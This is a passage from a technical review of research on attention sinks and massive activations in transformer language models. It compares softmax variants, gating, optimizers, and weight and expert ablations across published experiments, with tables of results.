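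An and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different comparison. Let $a'_t$ be the share of attention that an added key would receive from token $t$, and let $u_t$ be the head's ordinary softmax output. They trained one GPT-2 model with each of these designs:

$$o_t = u_t + a'_t v' \qquad \text{and} \qquad o_t = (1 - a'_t)\,u_t + a'_t v'$$

Both designs add a constant vector whose strength varies with the token. The design on the right also shrinks the ordinary output, and only that design prevented extreme activations. Their model with a learned multiplier on $u_t$ also had none, and its perplexity was 26.95, compared with 27.24 for the standard model. Gu and colleagues' key with a value of zero gives $(1 - a'_t)u_t$, which shrinks the output without adding a constant. Both groups' results therefore suggest that the heads need a way to shrink their ordinary output, not an added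 constant.

In their most informative experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key and fixed the matching value at a vector whose norm they increased from one model to the next. The softmax and the number of learned parameters stayed the same across these models.

| Length of the fixed value | Sink rate at the added key | Sink rate at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
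| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

Attending to the added key adds nothing to the hidden state when its value vector is zero, but a value vector with a large norm adds an unwanted vector, so the key no longer works for a head that has nothing to add. As the norm grew, the attention sink moved back to the first token, and massive activations appeared there too. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72.

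The length of this vector probably affects the first token's activations only by making the added key a worse place for unused attention. The experiment therefore supports the view that massive activations develop because heads need a sink on a real token. It does not show whether the sink or the massive activations come first in training. A model might form a weak sink that then leads to massive activations, or it might develop large activations that make a strong sink possible.

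### Several remedies as one kind of gate

Miller's softmax with an added 1, the key with a value of zero and the learned sink in OpenAI's gpt-oss models all have the same form. Each adds a term $e^b$ to the softmax denominator without adding a value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) includes a short proof, for a constant $b$, that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by a gate:

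$$\frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{e^b + \sum_i e^{z_{ti}}} = a_{tj}\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_i e^{z_{ti}} - b\Big)$$

The step consists of dividing the numerator and denominator by the ordinary softmax sum. The designs differ in how they set the gate:

| Design | What sets the gate |
|---|---|
| Miller's formula | The logits, with $b = 0$ |
| gpt-oss | The logits, with one learned $b$ per head |
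| Learned key with a value of zero | The logits, with $b = q_t \cdot k' / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which varies with the query |
| Gated attention | A separate learned function of the layer's input |

Suppose a head attends over 100 tokens with equal logits. Under Miller's formula, closing the gate to 1% requires every logit to fall to about −9.2. If $b$ can rise to about 9.2, the gate closes to 1% while the logits stay at zero.

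The gate multiplies all of a token's attention weights by the same number, so it does not change which token receives the most. It can still lower a sink rate computed from the gated weights, even if the softmax weights stay the same. For example, a head that gives the first token a softmax weight of 0.9 has a sink, but a gate of 0.3 reduces that weight to 0.27, below the usual threshold.

### Sinks and large hidden states in a toy task

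In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) used Bigram-Backcopy, a task small enough to analyze, to study how sinks form during training. The model predicts the next character in a sequence drawn from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. Every sequence begins with a start marker.

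In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned to handle ordinary characters and the attention head learned to copy. At ordinary characters, where no copying was needed, the head attended to the start marker, whose value vector had become very short.

Guo and colleagues explain this pattern by mutual reinforcement. A short value vector makes the start marker a harmless target, so training raises its logit. Once it receives most of the attention, anything in its value vector disturbs the predictions, so training shortens the vector further. They analyzed a simplified model in which all other logits are zero. With the value vector held fixed and harmless, the start marker's logit $\alpha$ grows with training time $t$ as

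$$\alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

This rate follows from how much the attention left for the other tokens adds to the loss. When $\alpha$ is large, those tokens' contribution to the output is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$, and the extra loss is roughly proportional to its square, $e^{-2\alpha}$. The gradient shrinks at the same rate, so $d\alpha/dt \propto e^{-2\alpha}$, which makes $\alpha$ grow logarithmically with training time. Once the sink dominates, training four times as long halves the attention that reaches the other tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues argued in 2023 that a residual gradient would keep pushing the logits apart. In this toy model, the gradient never reaches zero, but it soon becomes very small.

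The theory leaves two gaps. First, Guo and colleagues prove that the loss is equally low at any value of $\alpha$ if the value vector compensates, so the best possible loss does not itself require a strong sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves the stronger result, on a related task, that softmax attention can reach a low loss only with a strong sink at every position that lacks a trigger. The second gap matters more for massive activations, because the reinforcement links attention to short value vectors and the analysis does not cover the size of the hidden state.

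In experiments on their toy task, Guo and colleagues found that the start marker developed an unusually long hidden state only in models with at least three layers. They then varied the attention function and the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same step size, while Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight based on its recent gradients.

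| Attention and optimizer | Sink at the start marker | Unusually long hidden state there |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with Adam | Yes | Yes, growing linearly during training |
| Softmax with SGD | Yes | No |
| ReLU attention | No | No |

ReLU attention sets the weight of every negative logit to zero and does not normalize the rest. Single-layer models with ReLU attention learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, and the start marker's logit did not grow. The SGD result shows that a sink can form without producing a hidden state with a large norm, at least in a very small model.

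They also deleted the output of the bottom layer in a model trained with Adam. The start marker's hidden state returned to ordinary size, and the sink in the next layer disappeared. Like other deletions, this is weak evidence about the large values themselves. Still, the two experiments illustrate how a sink can depend on a large hidden state in one model and form without it in another.

The toy results match some observations of OLMo-7B, a language model with published training snapshots. In layer 24, the first token and the period came to receive over 90% of the attention early in training, and the norm of the first token's hidden state then grew roughly linearly. Guo and colleagues also found a head in LLaMA2-7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Removing the head's output clearly raised the loss on code but hardly affected it on Wikipedia. The linear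 growth in both the toy model and OLMo is suggestive, but they did not retrain OLMo with SGD, so it is unknown whether Adam matters in the same way there.

### Separating the effect of the softmax from that of Adam

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul and colleagues tested the softmax and the optimizer in larger models. They combined Miller's formula with OrthoAdam, an optimizer they designed after noticing that the largest weights act on the same channels as the extreme activations. Adam scales its updates separately for each weight, which can favour particular channels. OrthoAdam multiplies the gradients by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's scaling, and then rotates the result back, so that the scaling doesn't favour any channel.

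The table gives their results for a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. The attention column gives the share of query-head pairs in which the first token received the most attention. The activation columns give the largest activation magnitude in each layer, averaged over all layers.

| Softmax | Optimizer | First token most attended | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | Perplexity |
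|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 22.9 |
| With added 1 | Adam | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 | 22.7 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 | 23.1 |
| With added 1 | OrthoAdam | 1.9% | 318 | 262 | 22.8 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate remedies, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. With the standard softmax and Adam, the first token's largest activation was about seven times that of the other tokens. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator almost eliminated this difference. OrthoAdam alone did not remove the difference and mainly reduced the values at other tokens.

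The experiment therefore mixes two kinds of outlier. The outlier features appear at many tokens and depend heavily on the optimizer. The massive activation is an additional spike at the first token, and it disappeared along with the sink. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that sinks could explain the most extreme values at the first token, but they treat both kinds as one phenomenon in their summary.

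This distinction may also resolve a conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found that Miller's formula did not prevent massive activations in GPT-2. In Kaul and colleagues' model, the largest activation still exceeded 1,000 with the formula. Anyone looking only at that number could reasonably conclude that the formula had failed, even though the first token no longer stood out.

The remedies also depend on each other more than the GPT-2 results suggest. In a LLaMA2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam reduced the first token's largest activation only when the softmax was also changed. With the standard softmax, that activation was 4,623 under Adam and 4,686 under OrthoAdam. With 1 added to the softmax denominator, it was 1,340 under Adam and 161 under OrthoAdam.

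In a series of shorter GPT-2 runs, the largest activation was 432 with Adam, 43.5 with OrthoAdam and 17.8 with SGD with momentum, although the SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. All of these runs used the softmax with the added 1 and had hardly any attention to the first token, so they do not test Guo and colleagues' finding that sinks survive SGD with the standard softmax. OrthoAdam did not prevent large activations when the normalization had a separate learned scale for each channel, as in LLaMA2. The largest activation was then 737.

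Kaul and colleagues also measure outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for a normal distribution. Multiplying a hidden state by 100 does not change its kurtosis, so a high value does not mean that any activation exceeds 100. Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis for one token at a time, which limits it to roughly the number of channels. Pooling all tokens can give far higher values from similar activations, so figures computed that way are not comparable with theirs.

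### Softpick

*Softpick* by Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji introduces an attention function that combines exact zeros with weights that need not add up to one:

$$\mathrm{softpick}(z)_j = \frac{\max(e^{z_j} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_i |e^{z_i} - 1|}$$

A token with a negative logit gets no attention but still counts in the denominator. With two logits of 1 and −1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0, so about 27% of the attention is left unassigned. If all the logits are negative, the head outputs zero. Keeping negative logits in the denominator also lets them receive a gradient, so training can increase the attention to a token that currently gets none.

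The softpick experiments used LLaMA-style models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 52 and 104 billion tokens. Replacing softmax with softpick reduced the sink rate, at the usual threshold of 0.3, from 63.41% to zero in the smaller model and from 14.96% to zero in the larger one. In the smaller model, the most extreme activations were −208 and 240 with softmax, compared with −45 and 36 with softpick, which occurred in the last layer. The pooled kurtosis fell from 33,511 to 341. Softpick therefore removed activations with magnitudes above 100 in this model, which is stronger evidence about massive activations than the lower kurtosis.

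The larger model gives a less clean comparison because it trained less well with softpick. Its training loss was 0.12 higher, versus a gap of 0.004 in the smaller model, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 49.4% to 43.5%. At the end of training, 21% of its heads were inactive on nearly all tokens, which the authors suggest may reduce the model's capacity. So some of the reduction in outliers could come from heads that never learned to do anything, rather than from heads that can switch off when they aren't needed.

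Short runs of the 340-million-parameter model, each lasting 10,000 steps, compare several remedies under the same conditions:

| Attention | Sink rate | Lowest activation | Highest activation | Pooled kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | −270.5 | 178.9 | 6,453 |
| Rectified only | 25.60% | −312.3 | 271.0 | 11,055 |
| Softmax with added 1 | 16.36% | −47.6 | 83.9 | 574 |
| Learned sink, as in gpt-oss | 8.78% | −36.3 | 106.6 | 1,800 |
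| Gated attention | 2.00% | −49.1 | 23.3 | 136 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | −59.1 | 25.4 | 282 |

The rectified-only version leaves negative logits out of the denominator too. Its heads can output exactly zero, yet it kept most of its sinks and had even larger activations than softmax. Its weights still add up to one whenever any logit is positive, and tokens with negative logits receive no gradient. Letting heads output zero is not enough by itself to remove sinks and large activations, perhaps because training cannot easily use this ability in this form.

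Sinks and outliers also fell by different amounts. The model with a learned sink had about half the sink rate of the model using softmax with an added 1, but a larger maximum activation and three times the kurtosis. Part of this mismatch may come from the sink measure, which averages the actual attention weights without rescaling them to sum to one, so a partly closed gate can push a head below the threshold. Each result comes from a single short run, and the differences among the better remedies may not last through full training.

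### Gating the output of softmax attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, returned to the kind of gate that Bondarenko and colleagues had tried in 2023, at a much larger scale. Their main version gives each entry of the head's output its own gate:

$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(W_\theta \tilde h_t)$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In a smaller version, one number gates the whole head. They tested both in a model with 15 billion parameters that uses about 2.5 billion of them per token and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The entry-by-entry gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, and the per-head gate lowered it to 5.792 while adding only 1.6 million parameters. Adding more attention heads, which added as many parameters as the larger gate, lowered perplexity only to 5.953, so extra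 capacity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Adding the gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, averaged over layers. In one layer, it fell from 83% to 4%. The gate acts after the softmax, so the attention weights still add up to one, but they no longer concentrate on the first token. Normalization therefore seems to produce sinks only when a head has no other way to keep its output near zero.

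The gated model in the *Softpick* comparison had no activation above 50 in magnitude, and An and colleagues' similar model had no extreme activations, so gates appear to reduce both massive activations and attention sinks, though not necessarily equally. In a small pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate lowered the largest hidden value by 52%, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the sink fell by 17%, which was within the variation between repeated runs. Neither model had massive activations by the usual standard, since both values were below 100.

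### Massive activations in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights it released in 2025, are full-scale language models with a learned sink. Each attention head has a learned number $b$ in its softmax denominator, so it doesn't have to put all its attention on real tokens. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b still has massive activations at the first token, and many heads in its middle layers use that token as a sink.

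They attribute this to the missing value vector. In their view, a sink that contributes nothing to the output cannot act as a bias, so the model still uses massive activations as one. But when Gu and colleagues trained models with a learned key whose value was also zero, the models had neither a sink at the first token nor massive activations. So the missing value cannot be the whole explanation, unless small models need a bias less.

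Another possible explanation is that $b$ is the same for every query in gpt-oss, whereas a learned key produces a $b$ that varies with the query. To keep the gate at the same value as the text grows, a head with a constant $b$ has to lower the logits of the real tokens further. If those logits are equal, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens requires a further drop of about 4.6. Sending attention to the first token may be easier to learn. No one has tested this by training otherwise identical models with the two kinds of gate at the scale of gpt-oss. Scale could also matter by itself, since Owen and colleagues found that even a learned key and value stopped attracting attention after layer 6 of a one-billion-parameter model.

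Sinks in gpt-oss are also harder to measure because only some of its layers let every token attend to the whole preceding text. The other layers limit attention to a window of recent tokens, so the first token gets no attention once it has left the window, whatever the state of the model. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) therefore recommends measuring sinks in gpt-oss only in its full-attention layers. Averaging over all layers would make the sinks look weaker than they are. The limited windows also explain why Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the sink score rise and fall from layer to layer.

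### A chain of causes or a common cause

The table brings together the main results. Because the studies measured activations differently, "absent" does not always mean the same thing.

| Change | Sinks at a real token | Massive activations | Activation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid without normalization (Gu and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Length of hidden state |
| Learned key with a value of zero (Gu and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Length of hidden state |
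| Learned key with a long fixed value (Gu and colleagues) | Present | Present | Length of hidden state |
| ReLU attention in a toy task (Guo and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Length of hidden state |
| SGD in a toy task (Guo and colleagues) | Present | Absent | Length of hidden state |
| Added 1 in the softmax (Kaul and colleagues) | Nearly absent | Spike at first token nearly absent, outliers at all tokens present | Largest value, kurtosis per token |
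| OrthoAdam alone in GPT-2 (Kaul and colleagues) | Present | Present | Largest value, kurtosis per token |
| Softpick at 340 million parameters (*Softpick*) | Absent | Absent | Largest value, pooled kurtosis |
| Gate on the head's output | Nearly absent (Qiu and colleagues) | Absent in GPT-2 (An and colleagues) | Values over 1,000 times the mean |
| Learned sink in gpt-oss-20b (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | Present | Present | Length of hidden state |

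At least three causal accounts fit the rows in which both phenomena disappear. Sinks might form first during training and then produce massive activations. Massive activations might instead form first, because heads need a distinctive key, and then produce strong sinks. Or softmax attention might produce each separately. Changing the softmax would remove both in all three cases.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proposes a common cause of attention sinks and massive activations, based on the tendency of gradient training to push softmax outputs towards a few large values. The authors treat the multiplication of attention weights by hidden states as a version of the same simplified system, and they argue that its dynamics can produce both phenomena. They offer this as an intuition about massive activations, and they did not run an experiment to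 test whether the two share an origin or one causes the other.

Results in which one phenomenon occurs without the other are more useful for choosing between the accounts. The SGD experiment shows that a sink does not always lead to a large hidden state, since the sink remained but the large state did not develop. But the experiment changed the optimizer for every weight in a very small model, so sinks may still play a part when Adam produces massive activations. The experiment using a learned key with a long fixed value tests that possibility more directly because it kept the softmax, optimizer and data the same. Massive activations disappeared when the sink moved to an added key and returned when it moved back, which would have no obvious explanation if the softmax produced them independently of sinks.

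## Removing the feed-forward output that creates massive activations (2024–2025)

The retraining experiments do not show whether an already trained model's sinks depend on its massive activations, and Sun, Chen and colleagues had not reported attention after their edits. From late 2024, several groups traced massive activations to the feed-forward block that produces them and switched off part or all of it. The first of these studies measured the damage to the model's predictions, and studies in 2025 measured attention.

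### The weights that write massive activations

In most recent models, the feed-forward block computes its output in two steps:

$$m = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h), \qquad F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\, m$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and $m$ is an intermediate vector with more entries than the hidden state. Each entry of $m$ is a product of two numbers, so it becomes very large when both are fairly large. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that massive activations begin in $m$. In Llama-3-8B, extreme values first appear in the $m$ of layer 2, and $W_{\text{down}}$ passes them into the hidden state.

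Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced that last step to single weights. If an entry $m_k$ and the weight connecting it to channel $j$ are both unusually large, their product makes up nearly all of what channel $j$ receives. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. The two groups' results agree in LLaMA2-7B. Oh and colleagues found that entry 7890 of $m$ is the largest, and the super weight connects that entry to channel 2533, one of the two channels where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

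Oh and colleagues then zeroed the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce the five largest entries of $m$. These rows contain about 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B's weights. In a second test, they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices. Yu and colleagues zeroed the one super weight in the original Llama-7B. Perplexity in the table is averaged over three datasets for the Llama-3 models and measured on C4 for Llama-7B.

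| Model | Edit | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 8.22 | 73.0% |
| | Five rows zeroed | 122.74 | 39.4% |
| | Only those five rows kept | 20.95 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 5.43 | 80.1% |
| | Five rows zeroed | 7,707 | 38.9% |
| | Only those five rows kept | 6.89 | 59.4% |
| Llama-7B | None | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| | Super weight zeroed | 763.65 | 35.1% |
| | 7,000 other largest weights zeroed | 7.57 | 69.2% |
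| | Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 476.23 | 50.1% |

Neither group reported how these edits affected attention. Oh and colleagues plotted attention only for unedited models, and Yu and colleagues tested the super weight's role by measuring activations, accuracy and word probabilities. The sinks may have survived in Llama-7B, because zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by only 75%. In LLaMA2-7B, a quarter of the largest activation would be about 656, still more than 3,000 times the median.

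The last row of the table also shows that the super weight does more than create the massive activation. Yu and colleagues restored the activation at the layer where it first appears and recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity stayed very high. They note that the weight should affect the same channel at every token. The 42% figure may be too high, because two of the seven task scores (56.93 on HellaSwag and 70.01 on WinoGrande) match the unedited model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%.

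Later work shows limits to where the method can be applied. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but reports that searching for the largest weights does not find super weights in all modern models. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) zeroed a few "sink neurons", which reduced the hidden-state norms of the first token and of repeated tokens. They took this as support for the neurons' role in creating the sink, although they measured the ablation's effect on hidden-state norms rather than on attention.

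Oh and colleagues also moved the start marker within a text, which gives limited evidence about attention without editing the weights. They found that without a marker, Mistral-7B had massive activations and a sink at the first period and none at the first token, contrary to what Sun, Chen and colleagues had reported. When the marker was placed in front, it acquired massive activations and became a sink, and the period lost its own. In Llama-3-8B, the size of the marker's massive activations varied with its position, but the attention it attracted stayed similar. This suggests that sinks do not depend closely on the exact size of the activations, as expected if normalization removes most of the variation in size, but moving a token also changes the rest of the computation.

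### Skipping three experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these studies to measure attention after such an edit. It used mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. The study found that three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B produce its massive activations, one in each of three successive early layers. In Mixtral-8x7B a single expert does so, apparently the same one that Oh and colleagues had identified under a different number.

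When Su and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B skip its three experts, the massive activations disappeared completely. They then compared the attention that a later token $t$ gives to the first token before the edit, $a^h_{t1}$, and after it, $\hat a^h_{t1}$, across the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$D_{\text{sink}} = 1 - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\hat a^{h}_{t1}}{a^{h}_{t1}}$$

This decay rate was about 90% or higher across the layers. The rate weights all heads equally, so a head that falls from 0.05 to 0.005 counts as much as one that falls from 0.90 to 0.09. Still, if the heads keep an average of a tenth of their original attention to the first token, at most a third can remain above the usual threshold of 0.3.

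Skipping the three experts raised perplexity on WikiText from 8.70 to 59.86, while skipping three random experts from the same layers as a control left it at 8.70. Su and colleagues did not report how skipping the random experts affected attention. That comparison would be weak anyway, because the router sends the first token overwhelmingly to the experts that create its massive activations, so skipping a random expert would usually leave that token unchanged. Skipping the three experts also affects any other token that the router sends to them.

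### Deleting the first token's update

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues restricted the edit to one token in October 2025. At a chosen layer, they left out the feed-forward update to the first token, so that $h_1^{\ell+1} = h_1^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1)$. All other tokens kept their feed-forward updates, and the later layers ran as usual. In LLaMA3-8B, a single deletion in the first layer was enough to remove the sinks:

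| Measure in LLaMA3-8B | Unedited | Update deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sink rate at the first token | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| Length of the first token's hidden state, relative to other tokens | 100 to 1,000 times | Within about 2 times |
| Entropy of the hidden states | Falls to 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |

Weaker attention concentration could remain below the threshold of 0.3, but a drop from nearly all heads to none is far too large for the choice of measure to explain.

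The edit directly changes only the first token, so in the first attention block after the deletion, the other tokens have the same hidden states, and therefore the same queries and keys, as in the unedited model. If a sink is missing from that block, the cause must be the first token's key. In later blocks, the evidence is less direct because the other tokens have already received a different value vector from the first token, which changes their queries and keys too.

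Massive activations build up in stages in Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward update in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2-7B and in layers 0 and 5 to 7 of Pythia-410M, counting from zero. They describe the results as similar to those in LLaMA3-8B, but their stage-by-stage comparison concerns entropy, not attention sinks. In that comparison, the full effect appeared only when they removed every stage. They list model-dependent exceptions among the limitations, such as sinks that persist after the entropy has recovered, but don't name the models.

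In some models, such a deletion has little to remove. In Gemma-7B, all tokens start with hidden states of very large norm, probably because of the token embedding. The model then shrinks the other tokens' states, so the first one stands out without having grown. In the Gemma-2 models, which normalize each block's output before adding it to the hidden state, the largest values rise gradually over many layers. Oh and colleagues removed all of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ from the layer they had singled out in these models and saw no noticeable loss of accuracy.

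### Why the entropy result does not carry over to sinks

The entropy in these experiments measures compression, or how closely the hidden states of all tokens lie along a few directions. To compute it, one stacks the hidden states into a matrix and divides their total squared length among perpendicular directions. If direction $j$ accounts for a fraction $p_j$ of the total, the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when all the hidden states lie along a single direction.

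Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation forces this entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The squared length along the leading direction, $\sigma_1^2$, then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. If the first hidden state is 100 times as long as each of 999 others, $M$ is about ten times $R$, and at least 91% of the total lies along one direction. The theorem involves only the lengths and directions of hidden states. It contains no queries, keys or attention weights, so it proves nothing about sinks, for which the paper relies on experiments.

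The size of a massive activation also affects compression and attention differently, because entropy is computed from the unnormalized hidden states, while attention receives them after normalization. Suppose the first token has one channel at 1,000 and 1,023 channels at 1, and 100 other tokens have all their channels at 1. Cutting the large value to 100 lowers the first token's share of the total squared length from 91% to 10%, which removes most of the compression that the theorem guarantees. After RMSNorm, however, the large channel shrinks by only about 5%, and the other channels grow about tenfold but remain small next to it. A sink that relies on the large channel could therefore persist until the value gets close to 32, the combined length of the other channels.

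Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues clipped the massive values in Pythia-410M to a range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$. As they tightened the limit, entropy rose and the sinks generally weakened, though the sinks changed less predictably than entropy. They suggest that the method of calculating the sink score may be responsible. Normalization is another possible reason, and it could also explain why sinks persisted in some models after compression had gone. Clipping tests the causal question more directly than deleting the feed-forward output because it leaves the ordinary channels alone, though it still changes the direction of the hidden state. The trend supports the view that sinks depend on the massive values in this one small model.

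### Correlations across layers, prompts and training

The correlational evidence is weaker for sinks than for compression. Across six models and about 7,500 mathematics problems, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated the change in the first token's length from one layer to the next with the changes in entropy and sink rate. The correlation was $-0.9 \pm 0.18$ with entropy at the same layer and $0.58 \pm 0.25$ with sink rate one layer later, so changes in length account for about a third of the variation in sink rate. LLaMA3-8B, the model with the clearest intervention result, lowers the sink-rate correlation and contributes least to this evidence, because its first token is very long in almost all layers and leaves few changes to correlate. Even a high correlation would be weak causal evidence, since two quantities that each jump once in the early layers will correlate whether or not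 one causes the other.

Comparing prompts shows that a massive activation does not determine how strong a sink is. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks in a set of 20,000 web texts. In Pythia-410M, attention to the start marker began at the same depth in both groups, once the massive activation had appeared, but differed in strength in the middle and late layers. Because of the causal mask, the start marker has the same hidden state in every text, so the differences must come from the queries and keys of the other tokens.

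The finding that sinks and massive activations emerge together around step 1,000 of Pythia's training is based on a single prompt and on snapshots from steps 1, 1,000, 2,000 and a few later ones. Either phenomenon could have appeared hundreds of steps before the other, and these snapshots would not show it.

### The missing control

In LLaMA3-8B, the deletion shows that the attention sinks depend on the first token's early feed-forward update. It is weaker evidence that they depend on the massive activations, because it also removed the update's ordinary values and changed the hidden state's direction, which is Chen and colleagues' main objection to such edits.

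The deleted update may not have contained the massive values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe deleting the update in the first layer, whereas Oh and colleagues place the origin of Llama-3-8B's massive activations in the second. This may only be a difference in numbering. If it isn't, the deletion removed an ordinary update that the second layer needs to write the massive values, and the sinks could have depended on something else in that update.

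Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe no control deletion of equal size. A good one would be hard to find because no ordinary update to the first token is nearly as large. As with zeroing, moving the massive values into different channels would be a fairer test. If the sinks survived, any hidden state with a very large norm would be enough to produce them. If they vanished, the later layers' key matrices must respond to the original channels in particular.

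In their second test, Oh and colleagues kept only the few rows that produce the massive activations, removing nearly everything else the layer's feed-forward block does, for all tokens. Llama-3-8B still reached 71.0% accuracy, and in Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row in each matrix nearly restored the original performance. The ordinary part of the update therefore seems to matter little to the model. But this is again evidence about performance, and even one entry of $m$ writes to every channel through $W_{\text{down}}$.

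Another way to reduce the risk of side effects is to substitute a realistic vector. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) applies this to tokens other than the start marker that become sinks in later layers. Replacing such a token's hidden state at an early layer with the average for non-sink tokens often prevented the later sink, and later swaps worked more often. Swapping only the token's feed-forward output or only its attention output could also prevent the sink, so the feed-forward block is not the only source of whatever later attracts attention at these positions. Each swap still replaces a whole vector, so it cannot separate the effect of the massive values from that of the ordinary ones. The single-channel experiments of 2026 address this limitation.

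## How normalization turns a massive activation into a fixed attention key (March 2026)

The deletion experiments show that sinks in LLaMA3-8B depend on an early update to the first token, but not how a huge number in one or two channels could attract attention in dozens of later layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues proposed an explanation for standard pre-norm models in March 2026. An early feed-forward block writes the massive values, and the residual stream carries them through the middle layers. In each of those layers, RMSNorm turns the token into almost the same vector, which gives it almost the same key. Some heads learn queries that match this key.

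They studied LLaMA2-7B most closely and checked the main patterns in other Llama and Qwen models. Most of their evidence for this account comes from measuring unedited models and analyzing their weights. They also varied the first token of the text and trained new models with changed designs, some of which test parts of the account.

### How a feed-forward block produces massive values

In these models, the nonlinear function $\phi$ in the feed-forward block is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and reduces large negative ones almost to zero. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. On 1,024 sentences, SiLU left the direction and length of its input almost unchanged at tokens with massive activations. For those tokens one can therefore ignore SiLU, and the block's output in channel $k$ becomes a quadratic function of the normalized hidden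 state:

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot \tilde h)(u_i \cdot \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\, \tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ is the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects intermediate entry $i$ to channel $k$.

In LLaMA2-7B, $U_k$ is exceptionally large only for the channels that carry massive activations, and only in the blocks that write or cancel them. For these channels, a single direction $s$, a vector of length 1, accounts for nearly all of the matrix's effect:

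$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and the hidden state, and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification. (The paper prints $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ in the last step, apparently by mistake, since the normalized state has length $\sqrt d$.) Squaring the cosine makes the block very selective. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 25 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.1, and most tokens have almost no component along $s$.

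All the channels with massive values share nearly the same $s$, so they should become massive together and in fixed proportions. Earlier figures from Sun, Chen and colleagues for LLaMA2-7B fit this well. The model's two largest activations average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Each deviation is 5.5% of the magnitude of its mean, as expected if the two values stay in fixed proportion.

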